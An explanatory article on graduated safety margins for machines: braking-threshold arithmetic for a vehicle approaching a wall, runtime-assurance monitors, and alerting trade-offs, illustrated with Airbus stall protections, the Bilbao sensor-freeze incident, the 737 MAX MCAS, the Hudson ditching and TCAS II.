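# Graduated safety zones for autonomous systems: watching more closely and acting less forcefully near a limit

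## How a safety margin with stages works

A graduated safety zone is a margin inside a safety limit, in which a machine changes its behaviour in steps as it approaches the limit. The machine operates freely when it is far from the limit. As it gets closer, it first checks its position more often or warns an operator, then moves more slowly or gently, and finally brakes, turns or climbs by itself. Airliners, cars, trains and factory robots all have such zones, which have different names in different industries but share the same few parts.

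The limit is the state the system must not reach, such as a stall, a collision or entry into a forbidden area. Slack is how far the system is from the limit. The caution zone is the region short of the limit where the system is monitored more closely or acts less forcefully, although nothing has gone wrong yet. A threshold is the value of slack at which the system moves from one stage of its response to the next. A stage may consist of closer monitoring, a warning, reduced action or an intervention, which is an action the system takes by itself to keep away from the limit.

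In *Dynamic risk management using geofences*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat draw capsule-shaped ranges around each driverless hauler in a simulated quarry. The hauler slows down or stops when an obstacle is in the yellow range, and the red range marks its emergency stopping distance. Other designs set thresholds on a probability instead of a distance. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) is a design template for software that supervises autonomous machines. The monitor estimates how likely the machine is to enter an unsafe region, and successive thresholds on that estimate can trigger a warning, a request for more information or a corrective action.

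Such a system can make two kinds of error. A nuisance alert is a warning or intervention that nobody needed, even if the system worked as designed. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses a separate term, false alert, for one caused by a fault in the alerting equipment. A missed alert occurs when there is a real danger and the system warns or intervenes too late or not at all.

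### Why a single hard limit fails

A rule that stops a machine only when it reaches a limit acts too late, because a moving machine has momentum. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has broken no rule, because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The paper therefore separates two sets of states. The constraint set holds every state that obeys the rules at this moment. The safe set is smaller. It holds states from which the controller can keep the machine inside the safe set for all later time, using only the braking and steering the machine has. In symbols, if the state x(t₀) lies in the safe set, then x(t) lies in it for every t ≥ t₀. A car with worn brakes has a smaller safe set than the same car with new ones, even though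 the constraint set is the same.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses the label "irrecoverable" for states between the safe set and the limit where no control input can keep the car off the kerb. The last threshold has to come before these states begin.

A safety margin must be wider to allow for delay, because the machine keeps moving while its sensors, computers and brakes respond. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, divides a robot's states into safe, warning and catastrophic ones, so that every path to catastrophe passes through a warning state. The size of the warning region comes from a worst-case analysis of how fast the robot's state can change and how long the monitor needs to detect the crossing and react. The monitor can also miss a crossing if the system passes a boundary after one reading and returns before the next (*Anytime-Valid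 Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, 2026).

Sensors are also inexact, so a machine may be closer to the limit than its instruments show. With a single edge, control can also switch back and forth rapidly, because the normal controller pushes the machine inward from just outside the edge and the safety controller pushes it out again. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) describes how an outside disturbance can force this switching to happen as fast as the disturbance changes direction. Its remedy is to blend one control law gradually into the other, so that the machine approaches the switching boundary ever more slowly. Another remedy is hysteresis, which requires a larger slack to leave a stage than to enter it.

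### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose that a vehicle drives straight at a wall, and that half a second passes between the crossing of a threshold and the moment when the brakes bite. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The first term is the distance the vehicle travels before it starts to slow down, and the second is the distance it travels while braking at a constant rate. In this example, gentle braking is 2 m/s² and hard braking, the most the vehicle can manage, is 4 m/s². At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the vehicle travels 5 m during the delay. Hard braking takes another 12.5 m, for a total of 17.5 m, and gentle braking takes another 25 m, for a total of 30 m.

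These two distances are natural thresholds. The vehicle starts braking gently at 30 m and, if that works, stops just short of the wall. If the gentle braking is weaker than expected or never begins, the vehicle brakes hard at 17.5 m, the shortest distance at which emergency braking still prevents a collision.

Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second:

| Speed | Emergency braking starts at | As time to collision | Gentle slowing starts at | As time to collision |
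|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 17.5 m | 1.75 s | 30 m | 3.0 s |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 3.0 s | 110 m | 5.5 s |

Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, or the seconds left if nothing changes.

No fixed distance suits both speeds. With the emergency threshold at 17.5 m, a vehicle doing 20 m/s travels 10 m before the brakes take effect, brakes over the remaining 7.5 m and hits the wall at about 18 m/s. With the threshold at 60 m, a vehicle doing 10 m/s brakes as hard as it can and stops 42.5 m from the wall, which is a nuisance intervention.

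A fixed time to collision works better, but is still inadequate because the time needed increases with speed. The time needed equals the stopping distance divided by the speed, or delay + speed ÷ (2 × braking). With a threshold of 1.75 s, the faster vehicle starts emergency braking 35 m from the wall and hits it at about 14 m/s. With a threshold of 3.0 s, the slower one starts emergency braking at 30 m, just where gentle braking would have been enough.

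Suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m either way. When it shows 17.5 m, the wall may be only 16.5 m away. If so, a vehicle that starts emergency braking at that reading will hit the wall at 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h. The designer therefore has to add 1 m to both thresholds, which become 18.5 m and 31 m at 10 m/s. When the sensor reads 1 m too short, emergency braking then begins 19.5 m from the wall, 2 m earlier than necessary. Errors in speed matter more. A vehicle travelling at 21 m/s when its instruments show 20 m/s needs 5.6 m more to stop, even with hard braking.

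The same error can make the vehicle switch back and forth between stages. Two readings taken at one spot can differ by 2 m, so near 31 m the vehicle may enter the slowing stage on one reading and leave it on the next. If it instead enters at 31 m but leaves only when the reading is 3 m above the entry distance for its current speed, a 2 m difference between readings is too small to make it leave the stage.

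Braking harder than planned can also make a vehicle alternate between slowing and speeding up. If it slows at 3 m/s² rather than the planned 2 m/s², the distance it needs shrinks faster than the distance it has left. Without hysteresis, it would leave the slowing stage at about 7.4 m/s with 18.6 m to go, speed up and have to slow again. With the 3 m gap, it leaves at about 5.5 m/s, and the cycle may still occur, but less often.

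The second stage has a subtler problem. A vehicle that brakes gently from the 30 m threshold reaches 4 m/s with 4 m to go. At that speed the formula for hard braking also gives 4 m, so the emergency stage starts during a normal stop. This happens because the formula adds the distance travelled in half a second at constant speed, although the vehicle is already slowing. The designer can correct the formula to account for braking already under way, or start the gentle stage a little more than half a metre earlier.

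### Distance, time and unused control ability

What stays the same in both rows of the table is the braking that the situation demands. Turning the formula round gives

required braking = speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − speed × delay))

The result is 2 m/s² both at 30 m and 10 m/s and at 110 m and 20 m/s. At both emergency thresholds it is 4 m/s². If slack means the share of hard braking still in reserve, the vehicle has a slack of one half when it starts slowing and zero when it starts emergency braking, whatever its speed.

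Road safety researchers use all three measures. *Deep Learning Serves Traffic Safety Analysis* (2022), a review, groups the indicators into those based on time, distance and deceleration. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces time to collision back to Hayward in 1972. It also describes a braking distance that accounts for the system's delay and adds a safety margin, much like the thresholds above. The required braking is called the deceleration rate to avoid the crash, which *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) defines for a car following another whose motion stays steady. There are many variants, and the index of *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) lists more than thirty.

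The measures differ in the information they require. Distance needs only a range sensor, while time to collision also needs the closing speed. Unused control ability needs an estimate of what the brakes can do in current road conditions, which may be wrong. If a wet surface reduces hard braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the vehicle at 10 m/s needs 21.7 m to stop. If it waits until the wall is 17.5 m away, it hits the wall at 5 m/s. Unused control ability adapts best to speed, but because it depends on this estimate, a cautious designer uses a pessimistic value.

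### What changes as slack shrinks

A stage can change how often the system takes measurements, how strongly it may act, or who is in control. A design may use one of these without the others.

Checking more often helps because the gap between readings adds to the delay. A vehicle at 10 m/s that checks its distance every 3 s may travel 30 m, its entire gentle stopping distance, before it notices anything. But constant checking uses up power and communication capacity. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer, 2025) tests a compromise on a simulated drone with a geofence (a virtual boundary on the map) and an altitude limit. The drone's position and altitude sensors shared a narrow data link with two barometers that were collecting measurements for an experiment. The position check had low priority up to half the permitted distance, medium priority up to three quarters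 and high priority beyond that. The altitude check followed the same fractions. A deadline forced a check of each at least every 3 s. Over ten flights, this monitor detected violations as early as one that read every sensor twice a second, while using half as much data. It detected them significantly sooner than a fixed-rate monitor that used the same amount of data. The test covers only detection, since the monitor did not control the drone.

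Ornee, Shisher and colleagues (2025) derive a similar rule mathematically in *Remote Safety Monitoring*. Their monitor tracks many machines over too few radio channels, so it has to select which machines send updates. If a machine's last report put it near a safety boundary, it may have crossed the boundary since, and the monitor needs frequent updates. An old report is usually good enough for a machine that was far from the boundary.

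How strongly the system acts can vary by stage. The quarry haulers slow down in one range and make an emergency stop in the next. A safety layer can also make small corrections to the commands it receives. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes filtering, which changes a command slightly to keep the aircraft within its limits, from switching, which replaces the command with a planned safety manoeuvre and then hands control back. One way to filter is to use the safe command closest to the one the main controller requested. Barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach a boundary, often define which commands are safe.

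A stronger safety response is not always safer. Masson cites research finding that most injuries in accidents between people and robots came from people being crushed against an object. If the robot shuts down while pressing someone against an object, that person stays trapped.

A backup controller can take over from the main one, which may be a human, a conventional program or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues call this arrangement run time assurance. It is useful because engineers can verify a simple backup thoroughly even when they cannot verify the main controller. They still have to decide when to return control to the main controller. In a latched design, the backup keeps control until a release condition holds, while in an unlatched design control can pass back and forth often, which brings back the switching problem.

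A takeover may also happen because the measurement of the slack has become unreliable. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a driverless racing car with normal, degraded and emergency-stop modes, and a monitor that checks for sensor dropouts and inconsistent speed measurements. In *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2026), a supervisor on a 6000 kg mobile robot switches to braking and a safe return after faults or inconsistent position estimates. In the wall example, this would mean that the sensing error has grown from 1 m to an unknown size, so no threshold is sure to be wide enough.

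### Wide zones and narrow zones

Widening a caution zone reduces performance and produces more nuisance alerts, but narrowing it produces more missed alerts. A diagram by James Kuchar, in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, plots the probability of a successful alert against the probability of a false alarm. Moving the threshold moves the system along a curve, so raising the probability of a successful alert also raises the probability of a false alarm. Improving the curve itself requires better sensors or better prediction.

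Lee, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Alerting and Guidance Performance of a UAS Detect-And-Avoid System*, tested alert thresholds for drones that have to stay clear of other aircraft. They ran 18 simulations with recorded air traffic, combining nine threshold settings with two ways of predicting flight paths. Larger distance thresholds gave pilots earlier alerts and fewer missed ones, but also more alerts for aircraft that would have passed at a safe distance. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, where an alarm stops the system, more runs became unsafe when the alarm came later. The share was 10.56% even with the most sensitive of three settings, and rose to 22.22% and 36.11% with the two that raised the alarm later.

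A very wide zone seems natural because a missed alert can kill, while a nuisance alert mostly annoys. Ornee and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is 1000 for mistaking danger for safety and 5 for mistaking safety for danger. If the system can only treat a situation as safe or dangerous, treating it as dangerous gives the lower expected penalty once the probability of danger passes about 0.5%. An alert at that point would be unnecessary more than 99 times in 100.

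The calculation leaves out how people respond after the first fifty. According to FAA guidance, frequent false or nuisance alerts add to a crew's workload and reduce its confidence in the alerts, and the crew may then ignore a real one. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017) collects cases where operators muffled or silenced alarms. In one locomotive cab, investigators found the alarm whistle wrapped in tape. At Los Angeles International Airport in 2006, controllers turned off the sound of a radar alert after a false alarm, and two days later a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet. Better equipment alone does not solve the problem, because where real danger is rare, even an accurate system may give mostly unnecessary warnings. US certification rules require designers of airliner alerts to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts (FAA, 2022).

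Automatic interventions do not depend on anyone's patience, but they can make a machine useless. Masson notes that a monitor that always applies the brakes is perfectly safe. To rule out such designs, the thesis adds a second requirement, permissiveness. In its strong form, this means that the machine must still be able to reach every non-catastrophic state from every other one, whatever the monitor does. An emergency stop that locks the wheels until a technician arrives fails this test.

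Using several stages makes the trade-off easier because each stage has its own threshold, and a mistake in an early stage does little harm. The vehicle at 10 m/s could start reading its distance sensor more often 110 m from the wall and would only use some extra electricity. Emergency braking at the same point would make the vehicle useless for any work near the wall.

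## Airliners near the stall: the Airbus angle-of-attack limits

The angle at which an aircraft wing meets the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing, lift falls and the wing stalls. Jacques Rosay, then Airbus's chief test pilot, explains in the company's *Safety First* (2011) that a stall depends directly on angle and only indirectly on speed, and that the only way to recover is to reduce the angle. The limit is therefore the critical angle, and slack is the number of degrees left before the wing reaches it.

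Pilots still watch their speed, because the two are linked:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the angle of attack. In level flight, lift must equal weight, so an aircraft that slows down needs a higher coefficient and therefore a larger angle. At 5 percent above its stalling speed, it uses 1 ÷ 1.05², or about 91 percent, of the wing's maximum lift coefficient. In a turn that requires 1.5 times the normal lift, the stalling speed is 22 percent higher. A margin in knots is therefore right only for one weight, flap setting and kind of manoeuvre.

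### Stick shakers and stick pushers

The older design has two stages. As the angle of attack nears the stall, a stick shaker vibrates the pilot's control column. If the angle keeps rising, a stick pusher on some aircraft abruptly pushes the nose down.

US regulations set minimum speed margins between these events. *Stall warning*, section 25.207 of the airliner rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the warning to begin at least 5 knots or 5 percent above the speed at which the aircraft stalls, whichever is greater. A knot is 1.85 km/h. The requirement applies when the aircraft slows by no more than 1 knot per second, so the crew has at least five seconds between the warning and the stall. A second requirement, for straight flight with idling engines, is that the warning begin at least 3 knots or 3 percent above the reference stall speed, an official figure on which other speeds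 are based. On an aircraft with a pusher, a neighbouring FAA rule requires that reference speed to be at least 2 knots or 2 percent above the speed at which the pusher operates. Together, the last two margins leave at least 5 knots between the warning and the push.

The regulation also requires the margin to leave the pilot time to react. In a turn at 1.5 times normal lift, with the aircraft slowing by at least 2 knots per second, a pilot who waits one second after the warning must still be able to prevent the stall. In icing, the delay is three seconds, with the aircraft slowing by 1 knot per second. A light or display that the crew has to be looking at does not count as a warning by itself. The warning continues until the angle of attack falls back to roughly the value that triggered it, so there is little hysteresis.

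Whether such a margin prevents a stall depends on how the pilot responds. Rosay describes a test in which an A340-600 slowed down in level flight at low altitude with its engines idling. When the warning sounded, the pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back to hold altitude, much as airlines had traditionally taught. With flaps and slats (the surfaces that extend from a wing to increase lift) retracted, the aircraft stalled even when the pilot reacted at once, because the engines took 20 seconds to reach full thrust. In the approach configuration, the aircraft came within 2° of the stall when the pilot reacted immediately, and it stalled when the pilot reacted two seconds late. The extra thrust made matters worse by pitching the nose up, because the engines were mounted under the wings. The FAA and the main manufacturers then agreed on a recovery procedure that lowers the nose before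 adding thrust.

### The Airbus stages

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have staged protections near the stall that work even if the pilot reacts late or wrongly. The sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, called normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor (lift divided by weight). As the angle of attack increases, the computers change what the stick can do.

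The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on an A320 that ditched in 2009 (NTSB, 2025) describes how the stages appear on the pilot's speed scale. The first is the lowest speed the crew can select as a target, shown at the top of an amber strip, although a pilot flying by hand can still go slower. A spoken warning, "speed, speed, speed", also sounds every five seconds when the aircraft's energy gets too low and the flaps are at one of their three larger settings.

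The computers calculate some other marks on the same scale from a weight that the crew types in. These include the minimum speeds for retracting the flaps and slats, which Airbus' *Safety first* (2015) gives as about 18 to 26 percent above stall speeds measured in flight tests. A typing error moves these marks but doesn't change the speed at which the aircraft stalls.

The next threshold is alpha-prot, where the strip turns black and amber. From here the stick commands an angle of attack directly. Holding it partly back gives an angle between alpha-prot and the maximum. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to alpha-prot and no longer keeps its flight path. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) on an A321 by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, an engaged autopilot also disconnects at 1° above alpha-prot, and the pitch trim, which holds the nose up without constant effort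 on the stick, cannot move any further nose-up.

When the angle of attack passes a set value, alpha-floor automatically increases engine thrust, and the crew no longer chooses how much power to use. Alpha-floor can help the aircraft climb away only if the engines are running.

At alpha-max, marked by the top of a red strip, the stick is fully back and pulling harder has no effect. Alpha-max is below the stall, so the pilot gives up the last bit of lift the wing could produce, but a pilot who has to climb away from a hillside can pull all the way back without judging where the stall is. Some military jets fly this kind of recovery automatically.

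These limits apply only in normal law. According to Airbus, they remain after any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The aircraft then switches to alternate law or direct law, and an audible stall warning replaces them. Rosay recommends flying 4,000 feet below the maximum recommended altitude in that condition, because at high altitude the normal cruising angle of attack is close to the warning angle, and turbulence could set off short nuisance alerts.

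### How the margins are set

The FAA writes special conditions when its ordinary rules do not fit a new design. Its stall rules were written for aircraft with stick shakers and pushers, so the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024), number 25-854-SC, replace parts of them for the Airbus A321neo XLR. They define the alpha limit, the maximum angle of attack, as the angle at which the aircraft settles in a test with the protection working and the pilot holding the stick against its rear stop.

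Airbus does not have to provide a stall warning in normal operation if the protection meets five requirements. The pilot must not be able to stall the aircraft with any manoeuvre. The system must also guard against stalls from gusts and wind shear, cope with the lower stall angle of an iced wing, and work in the abnormal flap positions that are likely after a failure. Its reliability and the effects of its failures must satisfy the FAA's general safety rule.

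A stall warning is required again after any loss of protection that Airbus cannot show to be extremely improbable. In icing, the warning must then begin at least 3 percent or 3 knots above the stalling speed. Outside icing, the special conditions give no figure in knots but refer to three paragraphs of the ordinary rule, which require a clear warning, a sufficient margin and the one-second reaction test. At a stalling speed of 120 knots, 3 percent is 3.6 knots, which an aircraft slowing by 1 knot per second would lose in less than four seconds.

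To demonstrate the protection, test pilots slow the aircraft by no more than 1 knot per second until the stick reaches its stop, then hold the stick there until the aircraft is steady. They do this in straight flight and in turns banked at 30°. They then repeat the test, slowing the aircraft faster. With ice, they go up to 2 knots per second, and without ice, up to the highest rate the aircraft can achieve. Boeing, commenting on the draft, asked for 3 knots per second in icing, the figure for the Airbus A350-900. The FAA kept 2 because an earlier A321neo with the same control architecture had met that standard. In the fastest tests, the aircraft may briefly exceed the alpha limit, as long as it does nothing dangerous.

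To limit nuisance interventions, the special conditions also require that alpha-floor not interfere with normal manoeuvring and that it not trigger in usual manoeuvres or in turbulence unless extra thrust is appropriate.

The wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at higher Mach numbers (speed divided by the speed of sound), so the limit falls as the aircraft flies faster. At high altitude, with flaps and slats retracted, increasing the angle of attack first causes mild shaking, or buffeting, which then grows stronger. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* defines the limit as the point where the buffeting would deter a crew from going further. Test pilots first find this point in direct law, with no protection, at various Mach numbers up to the maximum operating one. They then switch to normal law and adjust the protection over the same range, using slow and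 abrupt manoeuvres up to full back stick. At high Mach numbers, Airbus sets the maximum angle the protection allows where mild buffeting begins, well below the limit.

Alpha-max was 17.5° on the A320 that ditched in 2009, flying slowly with its flaps extended, but only 5.8° on an A321 climbing at Mach 0.675 in 2014. The computers therefore need a correct angle of attack and a correct Mach number to calculate the remaining margin.

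### Frozen sensors near Bilbao

There is evidence that the design prevents accidents. Airbus reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with such protection, but those aircraft are newer in other respects too, so the figure doesn't isolate the protection's effect. A 2012 incident shows the intended effect more directly. An Air France A321 approaching Paris lost speed without the crew noticing, and the high angle-of-attack protection came on. The aircraft was undamaged, according to *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection*, a report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

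On 5 November 2014 the same protection pushed down the nose of an A321 that was not close to a stall. The aircraft had left Bilbao with 109 people on board. Eight minutes after take-off, at about 19,500 feet and −35°C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow, froze. One reading stayed at 4.2° and the other at 4.6°, whatever the aircraft did.

The protection did not activate at first, because the computers derived an angle of attack of 4.5°, which was below alpha-prot. As the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose, alpha-prot fell to the frozen reading. The captain saw the protection band rise unusually fast on the speed scale, and the co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This was a sensible response to low speed, but the higher Mach number lowered the thresholds further. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot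 at Mach 0.675, alpha-prot was 4.2°. The computers treated the aircraft as 0.3° beyond it and lowered the nose.

The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disengaged, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet.

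Full back stick worked because alpha-max was still above the frozen reading. At Mach 0.675, the reading of 4.5° was about a fifth of the way from alpha-prot to alpha-max, so on a linear scale a fifth of full back stick would have held it. At Mach 0.79, where both thresholds were lower, the crew had to hold the stick two thirds of the way back. If alpha-max had also fallen below 4.5°, even full back stick might not have stopped the dive, as Airbus warned airlines a month later. The A321neo XLR conditions require that the pilot can always reduce the angle of attack, but the pilots near Bilbao needed to increase it.

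The third sensor, the only one that had not frozen, did not help. The computers compare each sensor's reading with the average of all three and reject a sensor whose reading differs too much. About a minute after the dive began, they rejected the third sensor. This method protects against one bad sensor, but it works only if two sensors do not fail in the same way at the same time, and cold, wet air can affect them all.

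The crew exchanged messages with technicians on the ground and tried several resets. Nearly an hour after the dive, they switched off one of the units that feed sensor data to the computers. This left too few valid sources for normal law, so the aircraft went into alternate law, which removed the protection. The crew could then fly without constantly pulling back on the stick.

The first official remedy followed the same idea. In December 2014 Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three data units in such a case, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory the next day. This would disable the stall protection and give pilots back control of the nose. EASA's *Angle of Attack Sensors* (2015) superseded the emergency order with a permanent remedy, replacing sensors with better ones, and the corresponding FAA rule also required a heating test of certain sensors.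 When the BFU and the manufacturer examined the sensors from the Bilbao aircraft, they found no dirt, damage or defect that explained the blockage.

EASA (2012) had already reported that all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 had become blocked during a climb, and that the protection activated when the Mach number increased. It suspected that the conical plates around the sensors had caused the blockage, and airlines had to replace them with flat ones. This addressed one possible cause, but the protection still relied on sensors that could freeze at the same time.

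A blocked sensor can also hide a real stall. In 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan during low-speed checks, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. When a reading is stuck at a small angle, the margin appears large even as the wing approaches the stall. Lowering the thresholds would not help much, because the reading no longer changes with the actual angle.

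### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acted on the angle of attack, but for a different purpose. The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up.

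MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false high reading activated it shortly after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had set up wrongly.

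FAA (2022), a summary of the agency's review, describes how MCAS responded to the false reading. When the pilots released their electric trim switch after using it to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset. Five seconds later it pushed the nose down again, and the cycle could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted. Each command moved the stabiliser another step from its current position. After several steps, the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

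Boeing's changes address each point. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act on their readings if they differ by more than 5.5°. It acts once per high-angle event and can act again only after the angle returns to a low value, which is close to hysteresis. The trim switch no longer resets it. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can still raise the nose with the column. The warning that the sensors disagree, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display, became standard. Boeing revised crew procedures, and the FAA required new training.

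Comparing the sensors makes a false intervention less likely, but the cap is still important because it makes a false intervention survivable and the comparison has limits. With only two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is right, so MCAS has to stop working. The comparison also misses the fault if both sensors go wrong together; the frozen readings near Bilbao, for example, were only 0.4° apart.

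In October 2026, the FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version, with what AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* describes as an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Airlines have to update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The changes address erroneous angle readings and let pilots silence stall and overspeed warnings. Older designs can also produce erroneous readings, though a false warning does not take control away from the pilot. *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed new requirements for the 737 after frozen vanes caused false stick-shaker warnings on MD-90 airliners.

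### The Hudson ditching

The protection can also restrict a pilot when its sensors are working. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, struck a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived.

The aircraft glided at or slightly below the lowest selectable speed for most of the descent, which left little energy for the flare, when the pilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown. Alpha-floor could not add thrust without working engines. According to an Airbus simulation, the aircraft was in alpha-protection mode from 150 feet down to the water. The captain pulled the stick back progressively below 100 feet and held it fully back for the last two seconds. Yet the angle of attack at touchdown was only 13° to 14°, short of the 17.5° alpha-max.

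The NTSB found that features of the protection mode had weakened the response to the stick. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes a more specific explanation, apparently from the investigation's performance study. That explanation attributes the weaker response to a term in the control software that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back. This damping is useful in ordinary flight, but it opposed the single strong pitch-up the pilot wanted just above the water.

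It is hard to say how much softer the landing could have been. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, on a path 3.4° below the horizontal. The target in ditching certification was 0.5°. In 11 of 12 usable simulator runs, pilots who knew what was coming achieved paths between 1.5° and 3.6°. In the other run, an Airbus test pilot reached 0.2° by approaching fast, levelling off just above the water and letting the aircraft slow down. Low speed was therefore a large part of the difficulty, whatever the protection did in the last seconds. The NTSB also credited the protection with letting the captain pull fully back without risking a stall.

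A low-speed warning might have helped earlier, but the crew probably never heard the callout because terrain warnings have priority over it, and 15 of those went off in the last 300 feet. The coloured strips on the speed scale still showed the low speed, but the NTSB noted that pilots can overlook them in an emergency. The terrain warnings were correct but didn't help, since the crew already knew they were about to land on water. They also suppressed the only alert about something the captain could still influence, the aircraft's speed.

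The NTSB recommended that crews switch off the terrain warnings during the final descent of a ditching. A separate ditching checklist already contained this step, but the checklist for a double engine failure did not, and the crew had no time to reach its ditching section. The NTSB also recommended training on the weakened pitch response. Airbus's courses had not told pilots that the aircraft might respond less to the stick in alpha-protection mode, as FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* also notes. The 2024 conditions for the A321neo XLR instead restrict the aircraft's design, forbidding excessive damping when a pilot pitches up from normal operating speeds to the alpha limit. Flight 1549 began its flare below those speeds, so it is not clear that such a rule would have changed the response.

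## Aircraft on collision courses: traffic warnings and avoidance orders

Engineers can measure a wing's stall angle in advance, but another aircraft is a moving limit, and its pilot may turn, climb or level off at any moment. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) estimates how many seconds remain before two aircraft meet. It first warns the crew, then orders a climb or descent. About 30,000 aircraft carry it, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* by Suchy (2024), who manages the FAA's TCAS programme.

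TCAS II works without help from the ground, as a last safeguard when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. Engineers began work on such a device after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. By the early 1970s they had versions that worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that these would give too many unnecessary alarms in the crowded airspace around airports. The US Congress required TCAS II on larger airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986.

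Engineers judge the system against a limit called a near mid-air collision, which is slightly wider than an actual collision. Two aircraft reach this limit when they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### Closer monitoring as an aircraft approaches

TCAS II finds other aircraft by interrogating their transponders, radio devices that automatically reply with the aircraft's altitude. It calculates the distance from the time the reply takes. Modern transponders have individual addresses, and TCAS II interrogates them every five seconds when the aircraft is distant and once a second as it nears the zone where a warning may be necessary. Older transponders have no individual address, so TCAS II interrogates them about once a second at any distance.

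Interrogating every aircraft every second would crowd the radio frequencies, which ground radars also use. The designers therefore limited TCAS II's transmissions so that the units in an area together block any one transponder no more than 2 percent of the time.

The slower rate does little harm at long range. Two aircraft closing at 600 knots get about 0.8 nautical miles closer in five seconds (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). A five-second gap is about 6% of the 84 seconds they have left at 14 nautical miles, but about a fifth of the 24 seconds they have left at 4 nautical miles.

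An optional feature, hybrid surveillance, reduces the radio traffic further. Many aircraft broadcast their position, usually from satellite navigation, and TCAS II can use these broadcasts instead of interrogating. While the other aircraft is far from being a threat, TCAS II checks the broadcast position with one interrogation a minute. When the aircraft is close in distance or altitude, but not both, it checks every ten seconds. When the aircraft is close in both, TCAS II stops relying on the broadcast and interrogates once a second, so that every warning and order is based on a distance it has measured itself.

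### A warning, then an order

The first alert is a traffic advisory. The crew hears "traffic, traffic", and an amber circle marks the other aircraft on a display. The pilots look for it and prepare for an order, but they must not manoeuvre on the warning alone, partly because TCAS II measures distance well but direction rather poorly. Pilots have sometimes climbed or turned based on the display without seeing the other aircraft, which can disrupt a controller's plan and create a new conflict.

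The second alert is a resolution advisory, an order about vertical speed. It may tell the pilot to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet per minute, to level off, or to keep the present vertical speed. It never orders a turn. The pilot has five seconds to respond, normally by disconnecting the autopilot and flying the manoeuvre by hand. Unlike the Airbus stall protection, TCAS II does not move the controls, so its thresholds must allow time for the pilot to react.

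The computer chooses the order's direction first, then its strength. It simulates a climb and a descent, each beginning after five seconds, and compares how far apart the aircraft would be vertically at their closest point. It chooses a direction that doesn't take the aircraft through the other's altitude if that gives enough separation. It then picks the gentlest order that achieves a target separation of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. It repeats the calculation every second and can weaken the order, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it.

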